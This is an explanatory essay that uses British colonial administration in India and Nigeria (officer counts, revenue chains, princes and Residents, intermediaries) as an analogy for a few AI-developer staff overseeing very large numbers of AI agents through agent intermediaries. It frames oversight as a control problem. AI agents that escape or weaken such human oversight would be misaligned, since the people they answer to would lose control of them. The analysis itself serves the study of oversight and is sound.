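# Colonial Administrations as a Precedent for a Small Staff Directing Many AI Systems

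## How few officers ran British India, and why compare them with AI lab staff?

The Indian Civil Service (ICS) was the senior administrative service of British India. From 1858 until independence in 1947, its members held the chief posts in the districts, the provincial governments and the central government. Between the two world wars it had roughly 1,200 to 1,400 officers in a country of some three hundred million people, which is why British rule is usually summarized as a thousand men governing three hundred million. British administrations in Africa had even fewer officers relative to population.

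The ICS was a cadre, a small, selected body of officers who hold the posts of command in an administration. Its members had formal command over a very large number of people who did the work of government, and relied on some of them to pass orders down and bring reports back up. An AI agent is a running copy of a model that carries out tasks with tools. When an AI developer (a company that trains leading AI models and uses them in its own work) sets many agents to work, its staff may be in a similar position to the ICS officers. A few employees then command the whole AI workforce, meaning all the agents the developer has at work at one time, and they may have to rely on some agents to instruct others and report on the others' work. Colonial governments worked this way for generations and left a long record of how orders travelled, what the officers failed to find out, who supervised them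 and how they lost control. The comparison is between structures of control and does not imply that AI systems are like colonised peoples.

### From trading company to Crown service

The ICS grew out of the East India Company, a British trading corporation that ruled much of India until 1858. The Company had not prepared to govern. Roy's *Indian Civil Service*, a history by an Indian professor who wrote while the service still ran the country, describes the turning point in 1765, when the emperor in Delhi gave the Company the *diwani* of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, the right to collect revenue and administer civil justice there. The Company did little with the grant until 1772. Its employees were bookkeepers and warehouse managers, many of whom had come out from Britain at fifteen or sixteen. In 1769 the Company made some of them supervisors over large parts of Bengal, and Roy judges that most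 of them failed.

For about twenty years the Company left open whether it would govern through Europeans, Indians or both, until Lord Cornwallis, the governor-general, chose Europeans around 1790. That choice explains much of the later ratios, because Europeans were expensive. Open Magazine's *The Un-Indian Civil Service*, a polemical essay without references, repeats a calculation by the American writer J. T. Sunderland from the first decades of the twentieth century. He calculated that 8,000 British officers earned £13,930,554 between them, while 130,000 Indians in government service earned £3,284,163. The averages were about £1,740 and £25. If Sunderland was anywhere near right, one British officer cost as much as nearly seventy Indian employees, which gave the government a strong reason to hire few British officers and many Indians.

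In 1858, the year after a revolt in the Company's Bengal Army, the Crown took over the Company's territories. The Government of India Act of that year reserved certain posts for a civil service, which the government meant to keep small. Ewing's *Administering India* quotes the principle that it should have only as many officers as were "absolutely necessary to fill the supervising and controlling offices". Candidates entered by competitive examination, at first only in London and later in Allahabad as well. Clerks and provincial staff hired in India did all the work below the level of supervision.

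The basic unit of this administration was the district. British India had 250 of them, according to Ewing, each run by one man. He was called a collector in some provinces, because his main duty was collecting revenue, and a deputy commissioner in others; "district officer" covers both. He usually served as a magistrate too. Open Magazine describes a 24-year-old district officer responsible for 4,000 square miles and a million people. That is close to the average of 1.2 million people per district, based on a population of 300 million.

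The districts were under direct rule, meaning that the colonial power governed them through its own officers and their salaried local subordinates. In large parts of India, princes instead kept their thrones under British supervision, which historians call indirect rule. A British official known as a Resident lived at a prince's court or in his territory to advise and watch him. This practice was older than the Crown's government, since the Company had needed representatives at Indian courts from the eighteenth century, when it was only one power among several. Supervising the princes took very few people. In January 1939 the Indian Political Service, which handled relations with them, had 92 Europeans and 12 Indians in its cadre posts, according to Hansard (1939), the official record of the British Parliament.

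Both kinds of rule depended on intermediaries, the local people and rulers through whom the cadre gave orders and received information. They included clerks, headmen, landlords, chiefs and princes. Only some drew a government salary, which matters for the counting that follows.

### How many officers the service had

Members of Parliament often asked how many officers the ICS had and how many were Indians, and ministers' answers are the best source for most years. In the table below, the figures for 1922 and 1932 come from one such answer in Hansard, those for 1931 from another in Hansard (1931), and those for 1943 from a third in Hansard. The 1919 figures come from Quartz's *How the British did everything to keep Indians away*. The 1939 figures come from Potter's *Manpower Shortage and the End of Colonialism* (1973), which takes them from an Indian Home Department file. Official returns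 sorted officers into "Europeans" and "Indians", and nearly all the Europeans were British.

| Date | European | Indian | Total | Indian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 1,177 | 78 | 1,255 | 6% |
| 1922 | 1,179 | 208 | 1,387 | 15% |
| 1 January 1931 | about 870 | 427 | about 1,290 | 33% |
| 1932 | 843 | 465 | 1,308 | 36% |
| 1939 | 599 | 587 | 1,186 | 49% |
| 1 January 1943 | 560 | 629 | 1,189 | 53% |

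The evidence for 1900 is thinner. Ewing writes that the service was overwhelmingly British until the twentieth century, and Quartz counts 52 Indians in it in 1907. A reasonable estimate for 1900 is a little over a thousand officers, about 95% of them British.

The total number of officers hardly changed over these decades, but the share who were British fell sharply. "A thousand Britons" fits the early 1920s and before. By 1931 there were fewer than nine hundred, and by the outbreak of the Second World War about six hundred, as Britain recruited more Indians to the service after 1919. Indian members also held senior posts. A minister reported that 105 Indians were serving as collectors or deputy commissioners (Hansard, 1934). If each ran a district, and there were about 250 districts, Indians ran about two in five of them.

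Ewing's claim that the service never had more than twelve hundred members conflicts with four of these totals. Differences in definition may explain part of the conflict. Some posts that normally went to the ICS were "listed", which meant that Indians from the provincial services or the Bar could hold them without joining the ICS. The minister who answered in 1934 counted 394 Indians in the ICS proper and 127 more in its posts, 521 in all. The returns for 1939 and 1943 include the holders of listed posts. The figure of 465 for 1932 matches neither 1934 number, but it probably includes some listed men, since otherwise the number of Indians would have fallen by seventy in two years. Even so, subtracting the 1934 figure of 127 from the 1922 total leaves 1,260 officers, which is still more than twelve hundred.

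The count for the last year of British rule is the most disputed. In March 1947 a minister told the House of Commons that about 500 Europeans were still in the ICS (Hansard, 1947). Potter found that the political scientist Ralph Braibanti had given 608 Europeans and 549 Indians, while the journalist Leonard Mosley had claimed that only 300 Britons remained. Potter checked the records of service in the official list for 1947 and disagreed with Braibanti's numbers. Braibanti's 608 is also hard to believe because it would mean that the number of British officers rose during the war. Home Department files that Potter cites show 585 Europeans in 1941, when London was reporting that it had almost run out of qualified candidates. The minister's 500 continues the trend and is the safest of the three.

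### What "a thousand" leaves out

The ICS was one service among many. A Royal Commission that reported in 1915 examined 24 of them, according to a House of Lords speech in Hansard (1923). The police, forests, irrigation works and state hospitals each had their own. In 1932 the ICS, the Indian Police, the Indian Forest Service, the Indian Service of Engineers and the civil side of the Indian Medical Service together had 2,112 European officers, only 843 of them in the ICS. The return for 1943 lists 31 superior services, including the mint and the Zoological Survey, and its columns add up to 1,771 Europeans and 2,175 Indians. One branch of the railways had 334 Europeans, well over half as many as the ICS.

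The total number of British officials depends on which ranks are counted. *The Indian Commission*, a 1930 newspaper summary of the report by the Simon Commission, the British inquiry into India's constitution, puts the British in "the whole service" at 3,500. Open Magazine gives 4,000 Britons in civil government in 1931. Hansard (1946) records a minister's answer that there were between 2,000 and 3,000 Europeans in the central, provincial and subordinate civil services combined. The figure of about 1,600 that he gave a year later covered only the superior services. These numbers are compatible, given the different dates and bodies they cover. None of them supports the figure in a remark that Open Magazine attributes to Stalin, that it was ridiculous for "a few hundred Englishmen" to dominate India.

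The army backed the officials. The Simon Commission counted 60,000 British and 150,000 Indian soldiers, along with 187,000 police, of whom 1,400 were British. An essay in Open Magazine puts the number of Britons living in India in 1931 at 168,000, with 60,000 in the army and police, about fifteen times the number of British civil officials. The ratio was similar in 1805, when the essay counts 22,000 of the 31,000 Britons in India in the army and 2,000 in civil government. Any account of how a thousand administrators kept order has to start with the British soldiers and the larger Indian force under British command.

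Indians made up most of the state's employees. Terence Creagh Coen, describing the Indian services, noted that each had very few officers, a vast body of subordinates and a wide gap in status between the two, as in an army. The 1946 answer gave the staff of the central, provincial and subordinate civil services as about 500,000. The railways, some of them under company management, employed about 730,000 people in 1932, of whom 712,159 were Indians and 13,544 were Anglo-Indians, people of mixed descent. Posts and telegraphs employed another 107,000.

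Nobody in London had a single total for government staff in India. In July 1933 the Duchess of Atholl, a Conservative member of Parliament, asked how many Europeans, Anglo-Indians and Indians worked in all the central and provincial services. Sir Samuel Hoare, the Secretary of State for India, replied that the government did not keep its statistics in that form and that compiling them would take "much time and trouble" (Hansard, 1933). Any estimate for 1931 must therefore combine figures from different years, with two large uncertainties. The figure of half a million civil staff dates from 1946, and the war may well have swollen it. It also may or may not include the police and postal workers, though it cannot include the railways, which alone employed more people.

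The population is uncertain too. Open Magazine's "approaching 300 million" for 1931 is a rough figure, and the total depends on whether it includes the princes' subjects, who made up between a fifth and a quarter of India's people and whom the ICS did not govern directly. Three hundred million is good enough as a round number, because a more accurate one would change every ratio by the same proportion and leave the comparison between them unchanged.

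| Who counts, about 1931 | Number | People for each |
|---|---|---|
| British ICS officers | about 870 | 345,000 |
| All ICS officers | about 1,290 | 230,000 |
| British civil officials of every service | 3,500 to 4,000 | 75,000 to 86,000 |
| British officials, soldiers and police | about 64,000 | 4,700 |
| All state employees and soldiers, without the railways | 0.7 to 1.0 million | 300 to 420 |
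| All state employees and soldiers, with the railways | 1.4 to 1.7 million | 170 to 210 |

By the first row, British India was extremely thinly governed. By the last, it had an ordinary, if modest, state apparatus, with one employee for every couple of hundred inhabitants and foreigners at the top. Both descriptions are accurate, because the famous ratio shows how few people held command but is very little guide to how many people the state used to carry out their commands.

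### The governed and the workforce

A careless comparison with AI confuses the two quite different groups of people beneath an ICS officer. One group had hundreds of times more people per officer than the other.

The figure of 230,000 people for each ICS officer counts everyone governed, few of whom ever took an instruction from him. They farmed, traded and brought up families, and they met the state mainly when they paid land revenue, went to court or dealt with a constable. Most of what happened in a district happened without any order from the government, and would have gone on much the same while the district officer was away. To "rule" a million people in this sense meant taking a share of their produce, judging some of their disputes and stopping them from overthrowing the government, but not assigning their work.

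The officers directed a workforce far smaller than the population they governed. It consisted of the clerks, tax collectors, constables and other staff whom the government paid to carry out instructions. If the civil staff numbered 500,000 in 1931, there were about 390 of them for each Indian Civil Service officer, or about 530 with the police included. Adding every soldier, postman and railway worker raises the figure to only about 1,300, which overstates how many people each officer directed, because those workers answered to officers of their own. The ratio within the Indian Police was of the same order of magnitude, with 680 officers in 1932 and a force of 187,000 in 1930, or about 275 men per officer.

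Some people did not fit neatly into either group. A landlord who collected rent from his tenants and passed part of it to the government was a subject of the state who also helped carry out its work, though he drew no salary. The same was true of a prince. Counting landlords and princes as part of the workforce would make the cadre's reach look greater, but payroll records can't show how far they followed orders.

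An AI workforce corresponds to the clerks and constables. Agents take tasks, carry them out and report back, and if things go as the developer intends, they act only on instructions. The closest counterpart to the three hundred million, if there is one, is the public, who live with the effects of what the agents do but are not under the developer's command. A developer's agents per employee should therefore be compared with the number of subordinates per colonial officer, which was in the hundreds. A developer with 1,000 staff would match the ICS of 1931 at around 400,000 to 500,000 agents. To match "a thousand ruled three hundred million", it would need 300 million agents working to order, and no colonial cadre ever directed a workforce of that size.

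## How did a district officer in India get orders carried out?

Land revenue, the tax on farmland, was the main income of every government in India, including the British one. *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (Banerjee and Iyer, 2005) puts its share of British revenue in 1841 at 60 percent. The tax fell due every year and brought in cash that could be counted, so the order to collect it is a good one to follow from the provincial capital down to the village.

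### From the province to the village and back

Around 1900, the United Provinces, on the northern plains, fixed land revenue for about thirty years at a time. A settlement officer, usually an ICS officer, spent several years in a district mapping fields, classing soils and comparing rents, then set a yearly sum for each estate. The estate owed that sum each year until the next settlement, less whatever the province forgave after a bad harvest. The provincial government therefore had little to decide each year. Its Board of Revenue, a small body of senior officers, and its commissioners, who each supervised several districts, mainly asked how much of the fixed sum had come in and why the rest had not.

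The collector passed the demand to his tahsildars, the Indian officers who were each in charge of a tahsil, a block of a few hundred villages. A district usually had between four and eight tahsils. Each tahsildar ran a local treasury, sent out the demands and pursued late payers, with clerks, messengers and inspectors under him. Between him and the collector was a subdivisional officer, either a young ICS man or an Indian deputy collector from the provincial service.

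Two people mattered in the village. The accountant, or patwari, kept the map and a register of every field, with its owner, tenant and crop. The headman, or lambardar, was one of the landowners, and he collected each owner's share and carried the money to the tahsil. The four main posts differed widely in who paid the holder and how easily he could be dismissed.

| Post | Who paid him | Who could remove him |
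|---|---|---|
| Collector | The government, by salary | The government, which usually just moved him to another district |
| Tahsildar | The provincial government, by salary | The Board of Revenue, usually on a report from the collector, who could suspend him |
| Village accountant | At first the villagers, through fees; later the government, by a small wage | The collector or his subdivisional officer |
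| Headman | The other landowners, who paid a commission of about 5 percent on top of the tax | The collector, who generally replaced him with a relative |

The tahsildar had the most to lose, because a bad report could end his salary, his pension and his chance of promotion to deputy collector. The collector had less control over the two village officers, the accountant and the headman, than his formal powers suggest. Few people in a village could read the registers, so the accountant's post tended to stay in one family. The headman was useful because his neighbours already deferred to him, and the collector had neither given him that standing nor could take it away.

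After each harvest, the headman paid the village's revenue in instalments at the tahsil and took a receipt, and the tahsildar sent the cash to the district treasury. The treasury sent its accounts every month to an accountant-general, who answered to the central government rather than the province and would notice if the collector's totals did not match the cash. The collector had lists of what each village owed and what it had paid, so he could see each village's arrears within weeks.

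Penalties for not paying increased in stages. A tahsildar could send a written demand and then have the defaulter arrested. Officers could seize cattle or grain. The collector needed permission from his superiors to sell the land itself. He could call on the police and the army, but in an ordinary year the threat of losing land or livestock was enough.

### What the collector could check for himself

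Checking the register on which the tax demand was based was much harder than counting the cash, and a false entry could move land from one family to another or hide a well from the next settlement officer. The accountant walked the fields each harvest and recorded what he saw. His inspector walked some of them again, the tahsildar checked a few, and the collector checked fewer still.

The collector did his own inspections in the cold weather, from about November to February, when he lived in tents and toured the district with his clerks. At each camp he could send for the village accountant, pick a field on the map, walk to it and ask the neighbours who was farming it. He also inspected tahsil offices, had the cash in their treasuries counted and took petitions from anyone who came. Whatever force the tour had came from the accountant not knowing which field the collector would choose. But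 in a district of a thousand villages, a collector who inspected a new one on each of ninety days would see only 9 percent of them in a winter.

He also seldom stayed for a second winter. In 1936 two-thirds of the district officers in British India had held their posts for less than a year, according to the political scientist David Potter, cited in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (Iyer, 2010). The accountant might have kept the same register for thirty years, having taken it over from his father. The officer had the authority to correct the register but knew the district least, so he depended on the tahsildar to tell him where to look.

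Appeals provided a partial check on subordinates. A landowner who thought the tahsildar had entered the wrong name after a death, or had refused a fair reduction, could appeal to the subdivisional officer or the collector, and from there to the commissioner and the Board. This cost the government little because the injured party did the investigating. Appeals worked only when someone had been harmed, knew it and could afford to complain. If the accountant, the headman and the tahsil clerks agreed on a false entry and shared the gain, nobody who knew about it had a reason to appeal. Such arrangements lasted for decades in the Guntur district of Madras.

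### Three choices of intermediary

This full chain, with a government record of each field, existed only in some provinces. Nearly all the farmland the British taxed came under one of three systems, which differed in who owed the tax.

In Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, and later in the Central Provinces and parts of Madras, a landlord, or zamindar, owed the revenue for a village or group of villages. According to Banerjee and Iyer, he set his tenants' terms, could evict those who did not pay, and kept whatever remained after paying the government. He could sell his right or leave it to his heirs. Under the Permanent Settlement of 1793, the Company promised the landlords of Bengal never to raise their payments. Elsewhere it fixed the amount for a term of years.

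A collector in Bengal therefore needed a list of estates and a treasury, but no tahsildars or register of fields. If a landlord had not paid by sunset on the due date, the government auctioned his estate, and many old families lost theirs within a generation. Regulations of 1799 and 1812 let landlords treat their tenants almost as they liked, though later laws protected some tenants.

In most of Madras and Bombay, and in Assam, each cultivator owed his own tax under the raiyatwari system, named from the word for a cultivator. The government first surveyed every field and drew up a record of rights, which served as the cultivator's title. The tax was usually the money value of a share of the average crop, and the government revised it from time to time. The village accountant and headman remained, but they now collected from named people for the government. In Madras a senior officer went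 through each village's accounts once a year at a public sitting, where cultivators could dispute the entries.

The northern provinces and the Punjab used the mahalwari system, under which a village body, represented by a spokesman called the lambardar, owed the revenue jointly. Some bodies consisted of a single family, which was effectively a landlord. Others had many members, whose shares depended on either descent or the land each actually held. Settlement officers used a good deal of guesswork to set the amount. An 1878 report quoted by Banerjee and Iyer lists recorded rents, soils, the tenants' caste, irrigation and access to manure as factors.

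| | Landlord | Individual cultivator | Village body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owed the tax | One landlord for a village or several | Each cultivator | The owners jointly |
| What the government had to record | Estates and their dues | Every field and its holder | Every field, plus each owner's share |
| Whom it could penalise for arrears | The landlord | The cultivator | The village body and its members |
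| Districts in Banerjee and Iyer's sample | 52 | 56 | 58 |

The choice depended partly on cost. Working through landlords required much less administrative machinery, and the areas the British took early, when they had few officers and knew little, mostly got landlords. Once the Company had promised a landlord his rights, taking them back was expensive.

Local knowledge played a smaller part than one might expect in deciding who paid the land revenue. In Madras, Sir Thomas Munro argued that cultivators should pay the government directly because they would then farm better and face fewer arbitrary seizures, and because they were too weak to resist paying. He also said this was the ancient custom of the south. The Madras Board of Revenue claimed the same advantages for collecting through landlords, and said that was the ancient custom. The Board won at first, but Munro went to London and persuaded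 the Company's directors, who ordered the change across the province after 1820. On the northern plains, an 1819 memorandum by Holt Mackenzie, the secretary of the revenue board there, had a similar effect. He claimed that every village had historically had a body of owners, and a regulation of 1822 based the new system on that claim.

Officials who knew little about the countryside sometimes mistook local men for established intermediaries, and gave them that position by treating them as if they already held it. In Bengal the British mistook local chieftains for large farmers. In the Central Provinces they introduced a landlord class where none had existed. In Aligarh, in the north, the first officials leased a whole tract to one raja for life for 80,000 rupees, and a later settlement officer wrote that this left the old village communities "entirely at his mercy". In several places such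 men kept their position after the policy changed.

The British could also reverse a choice for political reasons. They annexed Oudh in 1856 and were surveying it for a village settlement when the revolt of 1857 broke out. Afterwards they wanted the support of its great landlords, so they returned land they had taken from several of them and in 1859 declared the landlords' ownership permanent and hereditary. The historian Ronald Robinson later built a general theory of empire on bargains of this kind.

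A collector who taxed landlords got his money from a short list of people but learned almost nothing about the land. Taxing individual cultivators taught him far more and let him raise the tax as harvests grew, but he needed thousands of village accountants to report honestly. The British often revised rents in these districts. In Bengal they could not raise what the landlords owed, and the landlords grew rich on the difference during a century of rising prices and output.

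### Princes and Residents

The princes were intermediaries on a larger scale who taxed and judged their own subjects. Iyer counts about 680 officially recognized princely states in 1910. They covered about 45 percent of India's area, but some consisted of only a few villages, while Hyderabad had 98,000 square miles. Rulers of the highest class could sentence their subjects to death, but those of the third class could try only small civil suits.

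Before 1818 the East India Company mostly avoided responsibility for the states beyond its borders, although it still annexed much land, mostly by war. Once it had beaten its last serious rivals in central India, it made every state politically subordinate. A prince could no longer declare war, deal with other states or employ Europeans without permission. Many treaties limited his army, some placed British troops on his land, and most required a yearly tribute. Among the states Iyer studied, tribute ranged from nothing to 28 percent of state revenue. The prince kept control of internal affairs, except where he had made particular promises. The ruler of Panna, for instance, had to abolish the burning of widows.

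A Resident worked from the prince's capital and, unlike a collector with his tahsildars, could not give orders to the prince's officials. He advised the ruler and reported to his own government. Roy writes that the early Residents had to be polished, fluent in Indian languages and "tenacious of British interests". A Resident had no right to run the state's treasury, and much of what he heard came from ministers who had their own reasons for telling him. A Resident for each small state would have cost too much, so one political officer dealt with a whole group of them. Hogben (1981), in *An Imperial Dilemma*, puts the full strength of the Indian Political Service at about 180 posts in 1947. Even if all 180 officers had worked only with princes, which they did not, each would have had nearly four states.

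The advice had weight because the British could remove the ruler. After 1858 they gave up annexation, partly in return for the help many princes had given during the revolt, but they kept the right to step in against serious misrule. They usually replaced a deposed ruler with a son, brother or cousin, or put in an administrator or a council for a time. In Iyer's data, they deposed a ruler in 21 of 71 states between 1858 and 1947. How readily they intervened depended a lot on the viceroy. Under Lord Curzon, from 1899 to 1905, fifteen rulers abdicated under pressure or temporarily lost their powers.

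A prince could lose his throne for governing badly, although British officials decided what counted as bad. By contrast, Iyer points out that a landlord lost his privileges only if he failed to pay, which the government could check in the treasury books without leaving the district town.

### Did landlords leave a lasting mark?

India abolished taxes on farm income after independence, and several states abolished landlords by law in the early 1950s. Banerjee and Iyer asked whether the old systems still affected farming after that. They compared 166 districts of former British India, using yearly data from 1956 to 1987. For each district they calculated the share of villages, estates or land that was outside landlord control in the 1870s or 1880s. Where they knew only the main system, they scored the district as zero or one.

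Their basic equation, in words, is:

outcome = common effect of the year + β × non-landlord share + geography and length of British rule + error

The coefficient β is the gap between a district with no landlords and one wholly under landlords, holding latitude, altitude, rainfall, soil, coast and years of British rule constant. Non-landlord districts had 16 percent higher crop yields overall, 23 percent higher wheat yields and 40 percent lower infant mortality, and their farmers used 43 percent more fertiliser. In landlord districts, 21 percent fewer villages had a primary school.

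Banerjee and Iyer found that landlord districts had more rain and deeper soil than non-landlord districts, which should have helped their yields. To check further whether differences in land explained the yield gaps, they also compared only 35 districts, chosen so that each landlord district bordered a non-landlord one. The gaps in overall and wheat yields hardly changed, at 15 and 25 percent, but the gap in rice yields was no longer statistically significant.

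Banerjee and Iyer also used the date of conquest. After Munro and Mackenzie won their arguments, areas that came under British control between 1820 and 1856 mostly got non-landlord systems, whatever their soil was like. Coming under British control in those years raised a district's non-landlord share by about 33 percentage points. Estimates that use only this variation were larger than the simpler estimates, but less precise. The result for wheat was statistically significant, but the result for all crops was not. They kept the simpler estimates as their benchmark.

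Banerjee and Iyer base their explanation on timing. They found little sign of a landlord disadvantage in the colonial period, and most of the gap opened after 1965, when new seeds and public money reached the countryside. Between 1960 and 1965, states with many landlord districts spent 13 rupees a head on development, while other states spent 19. After 1965 the figures were 29 and 49. Banerjee and Iyer suspect that a century of conflict between landlords and tenants left people in the landlord areas fighting over land instead of jointly pressing the state for schools and canals. They consider this the most likely explanation, but they cannot identify the mechanism from their data. When they compared districts only within the same modern state, the gap in overall yields shrank from 16 to 6 percent and was no longer statistically significant. That fits an explanation through state policy, but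 it would also fit any other difference between states. Five states also contribute nothing to this comparison, because landlord control did not vary among their districts.

Other economists have challenged the result itself. Iversen, Palmer-Jones and Sen (2013) went back to the colonial documents and concluded that the Central Provinces had a mixture of systems. With that correction, they found no evidence that the landlord system had hurt farm performance after independence. This matters because 14 of the 52 landlord districts in the sample are in Madhya Pradesh, which covers most of the old Central Provinces. Banerjee published a response. Kapur and Kim (2006), in *British Colonial Institutions and Economic Development in India*, accept that non-landlord areas did better but find that they were ahead before independence too, which weakens the story about the 1960s.

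*The Colonial Legacy in India* (Iyer and Weir, 2024) extended the farm data to 2011. The gaps in irrigation and in new varieties of rice and wheat had become small and insignificant, but the gap in fertiliser use had grown and the yield gap remained. The paper uses the original study's land classification, so it does not settle the dispute over the Central Provinces.

Even if the original estimates are right, they cannot isolate the effect of having an intermediary. In Bengal the landlord system came with a tax that could never rise, so the government gained nothing from better harvests and had less reason to invest. It built almost all its canals in non-landlord areas. The sample also omits what became Bangladesh, which includes much of the Bengal territory that the 1793 settlement covered. The study is best read as evidence about the combined effect of landlords, their power over tenants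 and, in many places, a fixed tax.

### Did it matter who ruled, a collector or a prince?

After independence, districts that the British had ruled directly had crop yields about 24 percent higher than former princely districts, with similar numbers of schools and clinics. But Iyer shows that the British had annexed areas with much more rain, about 1,500 millimetres a year against 1,080, and less barren ground. They may have taken these districts because the farming was good, in which case the higher yields are not evidence of how they governed.

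She needed a reason for annexation that had nothing to do with the land, and found one in the policy of Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856. Earlier administrators had usually let a childless ruler adopt an heir. Dalhousie refused to recognise such adoptions, and when a ruler died without a natural heir he held that "the territory should be made to lapse", a policy that became known as the Doctrine of Lapse. In the thirteen years before he arrived, fifteen rulers had died without natural heirs, and the Company had annexed one of their states on that ground.

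Eight rulers died without natural heirs under Dalhousie. The Company annexed and kept four of their states, Satara, Sambalpur, Jhansi and Nagpur, which cover sixteen modern districts. In the other four, annexation failed for reasons beyond his control: a veto by the Company's directors, a reversal by his successor, an earlier agreement, or the succession of a nephew. Of the 65 states where no such death occurred, he annexed only three, and those for other reasons.

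Whether a ruler died without an heir in those eight years was close to an accident, so Iyer could use such deaths as what economists call an instrument. They changed the chance of British rule and, she argues, affected later schools and roads in no other way. Her sample is the 163 districts that had data and were still under Indian rulers when Dalhousie arrived. An heirless death raised the probability of annexation by 67 percentage points. In districts where one occurred, the share of villages with a middle school in 1981 and 1991 was 6.1 percentage points lower than in the rest of the sample. Dividing 6.1 by 0.67 gives an estimate that British rule itself lowered the share by 9.1 points, which is a large gap because only about a quarter of villages had a middle school.

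| Outcome in directly ruled districts, compared with princely ones | Simple comparison | Using heirless deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Crop yields, 1956–1987 | 24% higher | 9% higher, not significant |
| Villages with a middle school | 4.6 points fewer, not significant | 9.1 points fewer |
| Villages with a health subcentre | No real difference | 5.3 points fewer |
| Villages with a proper road | 4.3 points more, not significant | 19.8 points fewer |
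| Infant deaths per 1,000 births, 1991 | No real difference | 27 more |

Some of the gap dates from colonial times. In the 1911 census only 5.2 percent of people could read and write, and Iyer's method puts the directly ruled areas 3 points behind the princely states in literacy. Some princes had promoted schooling early. Travancore announced free primary schooling in 1817, and Baroda made primary schooling compulsory in 1892.

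Iyer tested the method on rulers who died without heirs between 1858 and 1884, after the British had dropped the policy. If childless deaths harmed a state in some other way, these states should have fallen behind as well. They did not fall behind on public goods as a whole, but they did have a significant shortfall of 9 points in primary schools. The bigger weakness is that the findings depend on only eight deaths and four lasting annexations. When Iyer used a method suited to small samples, the combined result for public goods remained borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the result for middle schools was no longer significant (p = 0.14).

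She then asked why the princely states did better. They raised more tax, 3.42 rupees a head in the 1890s against 2.47 in British India, but allowing for this left the gap unchanged. The advantage lay with states whose rulers the British had never deposed. Former states where the British had deposed a ruler had no more schools or roads than the directly ruled districts. Inside British India, areas without landlords had more public goods, but the land revenue system made no difference inside the princely states.

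Iyer concludes that incentives made the difference. A prince could expect to rule for about twenty years and could lose his throne for misrule. A collector moved on within a year or two, was promoted by seniority and faced nothing worse than a transfer. This argument is plausible but less secure than her main result, which relies on rulers dying without heirs, something close to accidental. Depositions depended on what the British considered misrule and on the viceroy's temperament, as well as on the quality of the government. The data also can't separate the effect of a long reign from that of the threat of removal, because princes had both and collectors had neither. And because the study compares two forms of colonial rule, it can't show how India would have fared without colonial rule.

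Iyer and Weir found that the gap in middle schools, clinics and roads between the two kinds of district had closed by 2001, after decades of programmes that aimed to bring every village up to the same level. Among other researchers studying different outcomes, some report faster growth in the former princely areas, and others report more private investment and less land inequality in the districts the collectors ran.

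## How did fewer officers still govern British Africa?

British administration in Africa is nicknamed "the thin white line" after a 1980 article of that title by Anthony Kirk-Greene, a former administrative officer in Nigeria. The line was the men who ran the provinces and districts: Residents, district officers, their assistants and cadets, who were the newest recruits. In Nigeria, the most populous colony on the continent, Kirk-Greene counted 431 of them in 1930, 363 in 1935 and 413 in 1940. For the late 1930s he reprinted most of a table of all the British territories from Lord Hailey's *An African Survey* (1938). *The Economic Legacies of the ‘Thin White Line’* (Richens 2009) takes most of its British figures from the same table and compares them with population estimates of the time.

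| Territory, about 1937 | Administrative officers | African population | Africans per officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 353 | 19.9 million | 56,000 |
| Gold Coast (now Ghana) | 91 | 3.6 million | 39,000 |
| Kenya | 164 | 3.1 million | 19,000 |

These officer counts are approximate. Kirk-Greene gives 331 officers for Nigeria in 1920, but Richens counted 265 names on the official list, which fits better with the counts of 239 for 1919 and 288 for 1921. The population figures are even less reliable, since several colonies had never held a census.

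Each of these territories had far fewer officers than the ICS, but British Africa had more officers relative to its population than India did. Richens's figures add up to about 1,300 officers for some 48 million people in British Africa outside South Africa, or one for every 37,000, while India had one ICS officer for every 230,000.

British administration in Africa was thin because its officers had so little staff and force behind them. British Africa had no counterpart to India's deputy collectors and tahsildars. Richens found no African in an administrative post before the Second World War in any of the colonies he studied. Africans worked for the government mostly as clerks, interpreters and messengers. In 1937 Nigeria had 2,324 police, about one for every 8,600 people, compared with about one for every 1,600 in India in 1930. Nigeria's army had 193 Europeans, while India had 60,000 British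 soldiers.

Money limited how many officials a colony could employ. Britain expected each colony to fund itself, and Frankema (2010) calculates in *Colonial taxation and government spending in British Africa, 1880-1940* that Nigeria's government never raised more than £0.3 a head in a year, in 1913 prices. In 1938 its taxes per head came to about five days' pay for an unskilled town labourer. When export prices collapsed in the early 1930s, the government cut the number of officers by about a sixth. It could not have afforded salaried officials like the tahsildars, so it needed people who already had authority and could live off local taxes.

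### The emir, the treasury, the court and the Resident

Frederick Lugard became high commissioner of Northern Nigeria in 1900. In 1903 his troops took Kano and Sokoto, the chief cities of a Muslim empire where emirs ruled the provinces. The emirs already had judges, tax collectors and written records, and Lugard kept each emir in office or replaced him with a relative. He later governed the whole of Nigeria and turned this arrangement into a doctrine that other colonies copied.

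The emir owed his post to the British. Under his letter of appointment, he had to obey the government's laws and follow the Resident's advice. He could not keep an army or raid for slaves, and the government reserved the right to levy taxes, make laws and choose his successor. Within those limits he continued to rule through district heads, whom he appointed with British approval. Many of them were nobles who had lived in the capital on the income from scattered estates. The British gave each of them one compact district and made him live in it.

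The same chain of officials collected the tax. A British officer toured a district, estimated what each village earned from farming, herding and crafts, and set a lump sum for the village. The village head divided the sum among the households and collected it, and the district head took the proceeds to the emir's capital. Roughly half went to the colonial government. The rest went into the emirate's native treasury, which the British set up a few years after the conquest. The treasury paid fixed salaries to the emir, the district heads, the judges and the emir's police, and the remainder was spent on things such as roads, markets and prisons. Each year the emir's officials drew up a budget, which the Resident reviewed before sending it to his superiors for approval. Officials had previously lived on whatever they kept back from the tax. Once they had salaries, keeping any back was an offence,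 and the Resident could check the written accounts for it.

In the native courts, Muslim judges called *alkalai* decided most cases, including those about debt, marriage and theft, under Islamic law. The emir's court heard the most serious cases and those about land. The courts sent lists of their cases to the Resident, who could order a retrial, change a sentence or move a case to a court under a British officer. Death sentences required the governor's confirmation.

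The Resident was supposed to advise the emir in private and let him give the orders in his own name. A district officer on tour heard complaints and inspected tax lists, but if he found a village head cheating, he was meant to tell the emir, not dismiss the man himself. Residents in Nigeria controlled the ruler more closely than those at the Indian princes' courts, because they saw his accounts and his judges' case lists. Deposing a ruler was the last resort in both countries.

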